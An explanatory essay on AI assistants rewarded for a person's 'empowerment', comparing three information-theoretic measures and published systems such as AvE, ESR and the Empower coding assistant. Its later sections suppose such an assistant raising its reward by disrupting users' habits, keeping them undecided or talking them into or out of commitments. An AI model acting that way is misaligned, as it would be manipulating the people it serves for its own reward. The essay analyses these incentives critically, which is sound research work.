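# Assistants that change people's habits and preferences to increase their options

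## How an assistant can be rewarded for a person's power to act

Most AI assistants act on an estimate of what their user wants. A smaller group is rewarded for how much the user is able to do. Such an assistant scores higher when the user can reach more places, bring about more outcomes or attain more goals, regardless of which ones the person cares about. Researchers usually call this quantity empowerment, a technical term only loosely related to the political one. It was introduced in the mid-2000s as a motive for robots and simulated creatures that had no task. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied it to people, building robots that clear obstacles, software that helps steer a vehicle and programs that complete computer code.

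Designers train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. The program tends to learn whatever raises the reward, including things its designers never had in mind. When the reward is a person's power to act, much of what the program learns depends on how the designers measure that power, and on whether the measure includes the person's own behavior.

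### Why designers avoid guessing the goal

The more familiar approach is for the assistant to watch a person, infer their goal and help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this can fail, using a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers door B, so its help is useless. A robot that doesn't guess the goal can instead work out which doors, if opened, would give the person more places to go, and it opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because A is too small for a person, and door D shut because D leads to the same place as C.

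A robot can guess a person's goal wrongly because its model of how people pursue goals is inaccurate, or because the true goal is not among the candidates it considers. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) add that people may not know their own goals, or may change them.

Du and colleagues also simulated a person surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person was boxed in at the center of a grid and the true goal was missing from a list of two candidates, the goal-guessing assistant succeeded in 55% of trials, while an assistant that maximized the person's empowerment succeeded in all of them. Typically, the goal-guessing assistant failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. When the list did contain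 the true goal, the goal-guessing assistant also succeeded every time, and it took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment-maximizing assistant. The argument for rewarding power is therefore strongest where the assistant is unlikely to learn what the person wants.

### Entropy and mutual information

Imagine an elevator with two buttons, one for the top floor and one for the basement. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

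H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, the sum runs over all outcomes, and entropy is measured in bits. If a person presses each button half the time, the entropy of the choice is 1 bit, the maximum for two alternatives. It falls to 0.47 bits if the person presses "top" nine times in ten, and to zero if the person always presses "top".

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells an observer, on average, about another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it:

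I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

The last term is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the action after seeing the result. Suppose the person uses both buttons equally. If the elevator works, the observer can tell from the arrival floor which button was pressed, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If both buttons lead to the basement, the observer learns nothing from the arrival floor, and the mutual information is zero no matter how freely the person chose. If the elevator goes to the wrong floor one ride in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

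The formula gives the same value with the two variables exchanged, H(S′) − H(S′ | A). This form is easier to interpret as influence, because it measures how much knowing what the person did reduces uncertainty about the future. The value can be low because the elevator responds badly to the buttons or because the person nearly always presses the same ones.

### Channel-capacity empowerment

The original score is defined in a way that removes the second of those limits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an agent, one that would make sense for a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money in the bank. They argued that all three situations give the agent more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also in a paper titled *Empowerment*, give the everyday example that most people would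 rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

The formula is

channel-capacity empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent senses after the last of them, and p(a) is any way of spreading probability over the possible sequences. The name comes from communication theory, where the capacity of a line is the most information it could carry under the best possible use. In this case the line runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its later senses.

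Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, the score is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For the person at the four doors, the hallway and each room count as one place each. With every door shut, the person can reach one place, so the score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With B and C open, they can reach three, which gives about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well leaves the count at three. Where chance plays a part, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best p(a) by repeatedly moving probability toward actions whose results stand out from the rest.

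That best p(a) is a means of scoring the state, not a prediction of what the person will do. Salge and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes a controller free to choose any action, regardless of strategy. Du and colleagues call p(a) a probing distribution and note that it never generates behavior. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise treats the maximizing behavior as a device for scoring the state. A person who has pressed nothing but "top" for twenty years still scores 1 bit in a working elevator. The score depends on the person only through what they can do and perceive.

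AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, turns the score into a reward for an assistant:

reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers whatever does not depend on the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight given to empowerment. Exact capacity takes too long to compute while a person is at the controls, so AvE estimates it roughly by simulating a handful of random action sequences and measuring how widely their end points scatter. Because the simulated actions are random, this estimate also does not depend on the person's actual tendencies.

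In the test with real people, 20 participants tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, sharing the controls with a software copilot. Both versions of the copilot earned reward for successful landings, and one also earned the empowerment bonus. Participants landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it. The copilot with the bonus had learned by itself to steady the craft. When the bonus's weight c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

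### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues dropped the maximization. They work with the human policy, meaning the probabilities with which a person takes each action in each situation, and they measure the influence that the person's actions have under that policy:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

In this formula, aₜ and sₜ are the person's action and situation at time t, and s⁺ is the situation at a randomly drawn later moment, with nearer moments more likely. The number γ, which is slightly below 1, gives later terms in the sum less weight and sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. Because the sum runs over time, an assistant can increase its reward by giving up some of the person's influence now for more of it later.

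The measure is called "effective" because, unlike capacity, it computes the mutual information from the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. A person who nearly always does the same thing therefore scores low, even where other actions would have worked. This choice is partly practical, since a training program has records of what the person did but not of what an ideally varied person might have done. Myers and colleagues also see an advantage in it, which is that the assistant helps the person toward the states their behavior is already directed at and doesn't waste effort on every possible state. This is an advantage only to the extent that the person's present behavior reflects what they want.

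A theorem also supports the score. Under strong conditions, the square root of effective empowerment, multiplied by a constant, is a lower bound on the reward that people obtain on average. These conditions are that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, every state is reachable, the horizon is long, and people choose better actions more often than worse ones according to a fixed rule.

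Their training method, Empowerment via Successor Representations or ESR, estimates the score from experience. It uses neural networks that turn three kinds of thing into lists of numbers: the situation together with both parties' actions, the situation with the assistant's action alone, and a later situation. Training makes the lists match when they come from the same stretch of experience and differ when they do not. Once this has worked, the degree of match indicates how much likelier a given future is than usual, either with the person's action taken into account or without it. Subtracting one from the other leaves

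log [ P(s⁺ | s, the person's action) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

which is large when knowing what the person did makes the actual future much easier to predict. In the working elevator, with both buttons in equal use, arrival at the top has probability 1 given the "top" button and ½ without that knowledge, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm (to base 2) is 1 bit. The assistant receives this quantity as its reward and adjusts its behavior. It then gathers fresh experience alongside the person, and the cycle repeats.

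Myers and colleagues tested ESR only on simulated people. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, ESR earned 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for AvE. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later used effective empowerment to build a language-model coding assistant called Empower, which they tested with 18 users.

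### Capability-based power

Neither of these scores mentions goals. An action that changes something nobody could ever care about counts for as much as one that changes something important. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to this, and start from a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of world states in which some condition holds. For each goal g they define a capability C(s, g), the probability that the person would reach g from situation s if they pursued it, with a discount for delay:

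- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without g
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next situations s′, in all other cases

They then combine the capabilities into one number:

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of requirements. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change the score. The logarithm comes from the requirement that scores add up when a person acts in two unconnected settings. The exponent gives more weight to reliable outcomes, so that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes counts as more powerful than one who can only choose between two coin tosses. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

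The assistant forms no belief about which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how the person would act for each goal on the list. The score depends on the person through this model. In Heitzig and Potham's worked examples, the modeled person is fallible. The person either picks better actions more often than worse ones without always picking the best, or acts correctly except for occasional random errors.

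A person's fallibility changes what the assistant should do. Suppose the assistant decides how many options to put on a menu, each leading to a different goal. An assistant maximizing channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their assistant would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is roughly six. If the menu grows from six options to twenty, capacity rises from 2.6 to 4.3 bits, but capability-based power (leaving the discount aside) falls from 1.1 to 0.6 bits because the person now picks the wrong option so often.

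The table below compares the three scores for the elevator. The figures cover a single ride, treat the two floors as the only goals, leave out the discount and set ζ to 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham consider natural. Except where noted, the person uses both buttons equally and makes no mistakes.

| Situation | Channel-capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment | Capability-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
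| The elevator works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The elevator goes to the wrong floor one ride in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| The elevator works; the person chooses "top" nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| The elevator works; the person hits the wrong button one time in ten | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |

Effective empowerment never exceeds capacity, because capacity is a maximum over possible behaviors and the person's real behavior is one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list this among several bounds relating the scores. The last two rows differ from the first only in the person. Effective empowerment drops when the person favors one button, even for good reason. Capability-based power is unaffected by this preference, assuming the person would press "basement" if they wanted to go there, but it drops when their finger slips.

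### Changing the world and changing the person

An assistant rewarded for a person's power to act can increase its reward in two ways. It can change the person's surroundings, for example by repairing an elevator or, in an example from Myers and colleagues, by moving an obstacle out of the way. It can also change the person, so that they act in a way that gets a higher score.

In a 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues observe that an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better part of the world or by modifying its own sensors and actuators. This raised no difficulty in their setting, because the agent modified itself for its own benefit. When an assistant tries to raise a person's empowerment, the second method means changing that person.

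How much an assistant can gain by changing the person depends on where the person enters the formula. It can gain least under channel capacity. Giving the person a new ability or sharper senses could raise that measure, but the assistant has nothing to gain from changing which of the available actions the person tends to choose. Effective empowerment depends on those tendencies. In the elevator example, persuading the person who favors "top" to use both buttons equally would raise the score from 0.47 bits to 1, even if the elevator stayed the same and the person had no reason to go to the basement. Capability-based power depends on how well the person would pursue each goal, so training the person to stop making slips would raise it from 0.70 bits to 1.

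Some ways of changing a person plainly help them. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to remove obstacles, and their unproven intuition is that it would also teach people useful skills. But they also say it might lead people to hold false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would make them less able to attain their goals, as can happen in coordination problems.

An assistant can influence a person's behavior even though each formula works with a given human policy or with none. A policy specifies what a person does in each situation, and the situation can include what the assistant did earlier. Heitzig and Potham state that their model of human behavior includes how people adapt to the robot's past conduct. Myers and colleagues allow for a person who keeps learning while the assistant trains. In both cases, the assistant's actions can change the behavior that determines its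 reward, and a bit gained this way adds exactly as much to the reward as a bit gained by moving an obstacle.

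## Why habits score low on empowerment measures

Effective empowerment is low for anyone who nearly always does the same thing, so an assistant rewarded for its user's effective empowerment can increase its reward by making the user less predictable. This incentive matters because much ordinary behavior is habitual, meaning that a familiar situation triggers a learned response with little deliberation.

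### The entropy bound

For a single decision in situation s, effective empowerment is

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s)

Entropy is never negative, so subtracting the second term, the uncertainty about the action that remains afterward, can only lower the total:

I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

The information a person's actions carry about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about what those actions would be. If an observer can predict an action with certainty, the score is zero, even if the action changes the world enormously.

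Suppose four roads lead from a commuter's home to four places: an office, a gym, a library and a friend's house. The roads are always open. The commuter takes the office road on 97% of trips and each of the others on 1%. Since the place where the commuter arrives reveals which road they took, the second term is zero and the score equals the entropy of the choice:

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

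If the commuter used all four roads equally, the score would be 2 bits, more than eight times as high, even though the roads and destinations would be the same.

Most of the 0.24 bits comes from the rare detours. Under ESR, the training method for effective empowerment, the assistant would receive a reward of 0.04 bits for a trip to the office and 6.6 bits for a trip to the library. The reward for each detour falls as detours become more common, but the average reward per trip keeps rising until the commuter uses all four roads equally. If 5% of trips went to each of the three other places, the average would be 0.85 bits.

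Improving the commuter's surroundings raises the score much less. If the assistant opened a fifth road and the commuter took it once in a hundred trips instead of going to the office, the score would rise from 0.24 to 0.32 bits. If the commuter never took it, the score would not change. Closing the office road would raise the score to 1.58 bits, assuming the commuter then divided their trips equally among the other three places, even though they could no longer get to work.

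*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced the measure, describes empowerment as the size of the set of futures that a person's actions could bring about. That description fits channel capacity better than it fits the paper's own measure. The commuter can reach just as many places with the habit as without it.

The bound also depends on what counts as the situation. Imagine someone who goes to many different places but always follows their calendar. If the assistant can't see the calendar, this person's choices look varied and score up to 2 bits. If the calendar is part of the recorded situation, every choice is predictable and the score is zero. So careful, well-informed consistency gets a low score too, not just habit in the psychological sense.

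Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe pursuing a goal and maximizing the information that actions carry as "opposite activities". A rational person with a definite goal tends to settle on one best action in each situation, whereas maximizing this information requires randomness. Once the goal is known, a person who pursues it without any randomness generates no such information.

### The same commuter under the other two scores

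Channel-capacity empowerment is 2 bits with or without the habit, so an assistant rewarded for it gains nothing by disrupting the habit. The assistant gains by getting the commuter to places with more onward destinations. If a railway station has trains to sixteen places, the commuter's empowerment for the next trip is 4 bits at the station and 2 bits at home. A longer horizon narrows this gap because the figure for home then includes places the commuter could reach through the station. But the reward still favors the station, even if the commuter would like to be at home.

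Under capability-based power, the effect of a habit depends on the model of the person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a mixture:

policy = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × deliberate choice

Here ν is the share of behavior that habit governs. Suppose the four places are the commuter's only possible goals, deliberate choice always picks the right road, and habit always picks the office road. With ν = ½, the commuter is certain to reach the office when that is the goal, and has a probability of ½ of reaching any of the other places. Leaving out the discount for delay and using an exponent of 2, power is

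log₂(1² + 3 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

Without the habit it would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This calculation uses the published formula, but Heitzig and Potham do not report the result. It also simplifies their model, in which both the habit weight and the person's degree of rationality can vary with the situation. In their 2026 paper, the mixture remains only as one example of how a designer might model people.

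The formula for capability-based power also lets a habit depend on the goal. An experienced driver who has decided to visit the library may get there on autopilot, and this kind of habit doesn't lower the score. A habit lowers the score when it doesn't depend on the goal, so capability-based power can distinguish skill from blind routine. Effective empowerment can't make this distinction because it doesn't include goals.

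The difference is largest for a person who acts at random. Except in the second row, the table assumes that the commuter wants to go to each of the four places equally often and that the assistant can't observe which one they want.

| The commuter's behavior | Channel-capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment | Capability-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes where they want to go | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
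| Always goes where they want to go, which is the office on 97% of trips | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Follows the office habit half the time and otherwise goes where they want | 2 bits | 1.55 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Always takes the office road, whatever they want | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks a road at random, whatever they want | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

The last two rows show that replacing a blind habit with blind randomness raises effective empowerment from its minimum to its maximum but lowers capability-based power by 2 bits. The drop is deliberate, as Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of 2 partly because it puts the score of a person whose outcomes are pure chance as far below zero as the score of a person with full control is above it.

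An assistant that maximizes capability-based power would therefore favor behavior that follows the commuter's goals, which sounds much more like help. But this requires knowing ν, which a travel record may not reveal. A commuter who takes the office road on 97% of trips may want to be at the office that often, or may go there out of habit. The two cases produce identical records, but the commuter has very different amounts of power in each. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, particularly in the parameters that describe human behavior. An assistant with such a model could record an increase in the commuter's power when nothing about the commuter had changed.

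### Taking over a routine, disrupting it, or moving the person

An assistant has several ways to respond to a routine that holds its score down, and they affect the person very differently.

An assistant can take over a routine without having to change what the person wants. For example, a car might drive a commuter to the office on weekday mornings unless told otherwise. The commuter still gets to the office, and the decisions left to them are the less predictable ones.

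The assistant can disrupt the routine by recommending other destinations, making the usual one less convenient, or closing the road. The commuter still chooses where to go but ends up somewhere else. Of the responses in the example, this one could increase effective empowerment the most, though whether an assistant would learn it depends on whether the person's behavior can change during training.

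An assistant could also raise a person's effective empowerment by moving them into situations where their routine doesn't apply. For example, someone may follow a fixed pattern at home and improvise when traveling. Encouraging them to travel would change which situations come up without changing what they tend to do in any given situation. Heitzig and Potham's model creates a similar incentive. They point out that if people are more rational in some states than in others, the robot will favor the states where they are more rational. By the same logic, it would favor states where habit has less weight.

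In practice, relocating people also tends to disrupt their habits. *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) followed students who transferred to a new university. Their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television survived the move only when the circumstances of each activity stayed similar. In some cases, students whose habits had lapsed began to act on their current intentions instead. This is some evidence for the more hopeful view that breaking a habit gives control back to the person.

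### Empower, an assistant that takes over predictable work

Ellis and colleagues used the entropy bound to build Empower, a coding assistant that takes over routine work. Like the autocomplete in a programmer's editor, it suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Ellis and colleagues reason that when programmers write boilerplate, the standard code found in nearly every program of a certain kind, their keystrokes are easy to predict and so carry little information about the finished program. If the assistant writes that part and then stops, the programmer next acts at a point where the program could go several ways.

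Training uses only code that already exists, which in these experiments came from language models standing in for programmers. The procedure picks a random point in a program and looks at the text that follows. A language model calculates how probable that text is, given everything before it. The procedure then selects the longest continuation for which

−log₂(probability of the whole continuation) < η

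where η is a threshold that the designers set, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that continuation and stop. In the simulated experiments η was 0.32, so the whole continuation had to have a probability above about 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which lowers the requirement to about 6%. The second setting is looser than the phrase "predictable text" suggests, although a passage of a dozen words or symbols can have a low probability overall when each one is individually likely.

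The language model that judged predictability had only the code written so far, not the programming problem. This matters for the same reason the calendar did. If the model had also had the problem, it would probably have judged more of the solution predictable, and the trained assistant would have left less of it to the programmer.

The rule rests on an upper bound: predictable text can't carry much information about what follows. Unpredictable text may also carry little. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. A predictable step can still be important. Most people click "agree" when software shows them its terms, but if an assistant did so on their behalf, they might later regret it.

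In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on a Python program to simulate either a player walking across a grid containing lava or a keyboard with unusual shift keys. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the small language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had Empower's training, while the other had no additional training and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (word fragments).

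| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

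The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Going by the averages, they accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total from Empower because it made fewer, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant. So the study supports the claim that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It provides little evidence about whether they achieved more, since Ellis and colleagues report no comparison of how many problems participants solved.

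The simulations do measure success, with a larger language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues tried three assistant models with two simulated programmers, and Empower had a higher success rate than every alternative in all six combinations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant and Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, Empower's success rate was 17.6%, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The closest result was 21.8% against 19.8%, a difference no larger than the statistical error. An early version of the paper reported an average improvement of 192%, but this matches only one of the comparisons in its tables, and the abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning omits the figure.

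Acceptance rates can also be misleading, because short suggestions are easy to accept whether or not they help. In one simulation with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, compared with 32% from Empower. But it solved 15.6% of problems with the untrained assistant and 28.2% with Empower.

Training doesn't reward Empower for making programmers less habitual, because the training text is fixed before training starts and nothing the assistant does to a user can raise its score. Empower shows that the entropy bound can lead to a useful and fairly modest product when designers respond to predictable behavior by having the assistant do the predictable part.

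### What habits are worth

Psychologists have mostly regarded habit as useful. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James advised people to hand over as much of daily life as they could to "the effortless custody of automatism", to free their minds for other work. He pitied people who had to deliberate over every cup they drank and when to get up each morning, though such people might score fairly high on effective empowerment.

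Diary studies suggest that much of everyday behavior is habitual. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had participants record every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They classed an action as habitual if the person did it almost daily and in a stable setting. Wendy Wood's later writing puts the habitual share at about 43%. Participants tended to think about something else during habitual actions, which fits James's account, and they reported less stress than during other actions.

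A more recent theory explains in information-theoretic terms why a person with limited mental resources would have habits. Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Policy Compression*, start from the idea that matching each action to the situation takes memory and time. They measure this cost as the mutual information between situations and actions. A policy that prescribes the same action everywhere costs zero bits, and one that responds to every detail costs many. The best policy under a limited budget has the form

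π(a | s) ∝ p(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, p(a) is how often the person takes that action overall, and β is larger when the budget is larger. The factor p(a) gives frequent actions a head start. When the budget is tight, β is small and the person mostly does what they usually do.

Suppose the commuter needs to be at the office on 97 days in a hundred and at each of the other three places on one. Checking every morning and always going to the right place requires 0.24 bits of information per trip. Driving to the office every day requires none and is right 97% of the time. Many people would accept that trade-off. If the commuter needed the four places equally often, checking would require 2 bits per trip, but driving to the office every day would be a bad habit because it would be right only a quarter of the time.

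Choosing roads at random also takes zero bits on this measure, since the choice doesn't depend on the situation. In the first case, it would take the commuter to the right place only 25% of the time. Random choice saves no more effort than the habit and loses most of the benefit, yet it scores the full 2 bits of effective empowerment.

Experimental evidence supports the theory. In *Human Decision Making Balances Reward Maximization and Policy Compression* (2024), Lai and Gershman found that people favored actions that were often correct across situations, even where another action was better. This tendency was stronger when people had more to remember or less time to decide. An assistant that discouraged habits would therefore demand mental effort that people may have had good reason to save, and the empowerment scores include no term for that effort.

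Habits also make people easier to work with. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot meets a person on a road. The robot has no reason to prefer either side unless the person habitually drives on one. If the person habitually drives on the right, the robot does best to commit to the right too, because that avoids collisions. The habit makes the person's goals easier to attain, which raises their capability-based power.

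### Habits that people have chosen

Some habits do more than save effort. A person who prays at fixed times, runs every morning or doesn't drink may have thought harder about that habit than about anything else they do. Such behavior is close to perfectly predictable, so it adds almost nothing to effective empowerment, and an assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would earn more if the person wavered.

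A low score does no harm by itself. An assistant only compares the options open to it, so if it can't affect whether someone prays, the low score for praying changes none of its decisions. But this protects the person only while the assistant lacks that influence. Taking over the routine, which worked for boilerplate code, isn't always a solution either. An assistant can order someone's groceries, but having it pray or run on their behalf would defeat the purpose.

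Capability-based power handles prayer and exercise better. Someone who runs every morning because they want to, and who would stay in bed if they preferred that, loses no power. Sobriety is harder to handle, because a recovering drinker may have built up routines precisely so that wanting a drink tonight won't lead to having one. Suppose the two possible goals for the evening are to stay sober and to drink, and the routine governs 90% of the person's behavior. The routine cuts their power for that evening from 1 bit to about 0.01 bits. An assistant that also counts later power might still support the routine, because addiction would put many later goals out of reach. But it would not treat the person's decision to stop drinking as a reason in itself.

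Assistants shouldn't leave every habit alone. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave moviegoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, even though they didn't like the stale popcorn. William James noted that habit keeps miners in the mines and stops the poor from rising up against the rich, and he seems to have counted this as a benefit.

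Disruption can also help people. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a 2014 strike that closed parts of the London Underground for two days and forced many commuters onto unfamiliar routes. About one in twenty of those affected kept to a new route after the strike, which suggests that their old one had not been the best available. These commuters gained a better habit, but once they had settled into it they were as predictable as before. Their effective empowerment would therefore have risen during the strike but been little or no higher afterward than before the strike.

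The popcorn experiment suggests that a better sign of a bad habit than predictability is whether the person keeps doing it when they no longer like the result. By this test, the moviegoers' habit is bad, and that of a runner who stops when injured is not. But the test could also flag the recovering drinker's routine, which is meant to continue on evenings when they would rather drink. To tell that routine apart from the popcorn habit, an assistant would need to know which of the person's conflicting wishes they endorse, and it can't learn that from the entropy of their actions.

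## How an assistant could gain from making people reluctant to commit

Someone with a habit could still act differently tomorrow, but commitments such as having a child, emigrating or entering a monastery are harder to undo and often leave a person with fewer alternatives. When that happens, all three empowerment scores tend to fall, including channel-capacity empowerment, which habits don't affect. An assistant rewarded for any of these scores can therefore gain if its user delays such a commitment.

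In the 1970s, economists worked out why it is often sensible for a person to keep options open. Their reasons depend on what the person might come to want, but an empowerment score can count options that the person will never want.

### Option value and learning

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied decisions that nobody can reverse, such as building on wild land, when the future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. A landowner who builds now is stuck with the building in the second period, while one who waits can still choose. If the owner will know the benefits by then,

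option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the owner gets by choosing after learning the benefits, and the second is what they get by choosing in advance. The difference is never negative, since an owner who has learned more can always make the same choice anyway.

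The same reasoning applies to personal decisions. Suppose someone can either buy a remote cottage that they could never sell or stay in a city apartment. Life in the apartment is worth 50 to them. Life in the cottage is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and they would find out which after a year of visits. They would then choose the cottage if it was worth 100 and the apartment otherwise, for an average of 75. If they had to choose today, they would take the cottage, at an average of 60, so the option value of waiting is 15.

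Waiting also means giving up a year in the cottage. If the person expects that year to be worth 10 more than another year in the apartment, only 5 of the 15 is left. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning while the choice stays open (15 here) from the net value of keeping it open (5). If the first year in the cottage were worth 20 more, the person should buy now.

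Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If the person already knows they would love the cottage, or if visits would teach them nothing, the option value is zero. But channel-capacity empowerment is 1 bit before the purchase and zero afterward in all these cases, because it depends only on how many of the two homes the person can still choose. The same holds for capability-based power if the two homes are the possible goals and the person could reliably move into either.

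Effective empowerment rises when a person is unsure what to choose, even if their doubt serves no purpose. Someone who is certain to buy the cottage scores zero for that decision, while someone who is equally likely to buy or not scores 1 bit, even if they have been going back and forth for years and have nothing left to find out. An assistant rewarded for this score could gain just by keeping its user undecided.

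### Preference for flexibility

Calculating option value requires probabilities and values for each alternative. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started instead from how a person ranks sets of options from which they will choose later, much as someone booking a restaurant chooses a menu now and a dish tomorrow. He assumed that the ranking is consistent and meets two conditions, or axioms:

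1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
2. If adding certain dishes to a menu makes it no better, then adding them to a longer version of that menu makes it no better either.

Kreps proved that, with a finite number of dishes, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when some list of possible future tastes reproduces it through the formula

V(menu) = Σₛ max U(d, s)

where s is a possible taste, U(d, s) is how good dish d would be for someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the dishes on the menu. The person ranks menus as if uncertain about what they will feel like eating.

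Suppose the person will want either fish or curry tomorrow, and the dish they want is worth 10 and the other 4. A menu with only fish is worth 10 + 4 = 14, and a menu with both is worth 20. Adding tripe, which is worth 1 to them under either taste, leaves the value at 20. Channel-capacity empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when the restaurant adds curry, and to 1.58 bits when it adds tripe.

The first axiom doesn't fit everyone. A recovering drinker may prefer a restaurant with no wine list, even though they could order water anywhere. An assistant maximizing channel capacity would prefer one that has a wine list. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who prefer commitment in some contingencies, for whom removing an option can be an improvement.

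### An assistant that always gains from waiting

Suppose a person can reliably attain any one of eight goals, which gives them 3 bits of power per period. One of the goals requires a permanent commitment. From the period in which they commit, they can reliably attain only two goals, which gives them 1 bit per period. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of the person's power, with a discount factor of 0.9.

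If the person commits now, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If they wait one period before committing, it is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. The assistant faces the same comparison after that period, so waiting still gives the higher total.

| When the person commits | Discounted total of the person's power |
|---|---|
| Now | 10 |
| After 1 period | 12 |
| After 5 periods | 18.2 |
| After 10 periods | 23.0 |
| Never | 30 |

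Whatever the discount factor, the assistant does best if the person postpones forever. Each one-period delay replaces 1 bit with 3 bits in that period and only shifts everything else back, so it always adds 2 bits as measured at the time.

This calculation leaves out what the commitment is worth to the person. A designer could reverse the result by adding a reward of more than 2 per period for being committed. But setting that reward correctly requires knowing how much the person wants the commitment, and the designers chose to reward power so that the assistant wouldn't have to know such things.

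The assistant would favor some commitments. Suppose that training as a doctor leaves the person with 1 bit for four periods and 5 bits from then on. The total is then 36.2, compared with 30 for never committing to anything, so the assistant gains if it can talk the person into medical school. With a discount factor of 0.7, the total is 6.5 for training and 10 for never committing, so the assistant gains by talking the person out of it. Both results are the same whether or not the person wants to be a doctor.

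### Obstructing a choice and changing a wish

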